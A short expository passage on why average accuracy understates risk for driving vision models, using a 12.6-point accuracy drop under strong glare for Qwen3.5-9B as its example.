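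Even without an attacker, average accuracy can be the wrong measure. Suppose strong glare affects 2% of driving time and lowers a model's accuracy by 12.6 points, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B. The average over all driving falls by only a quarter of a point. But the extra errors all happen when the driver is facing a low sun and also sees poorly, and the next camera frame may not correct them because it will probably have the same glare.
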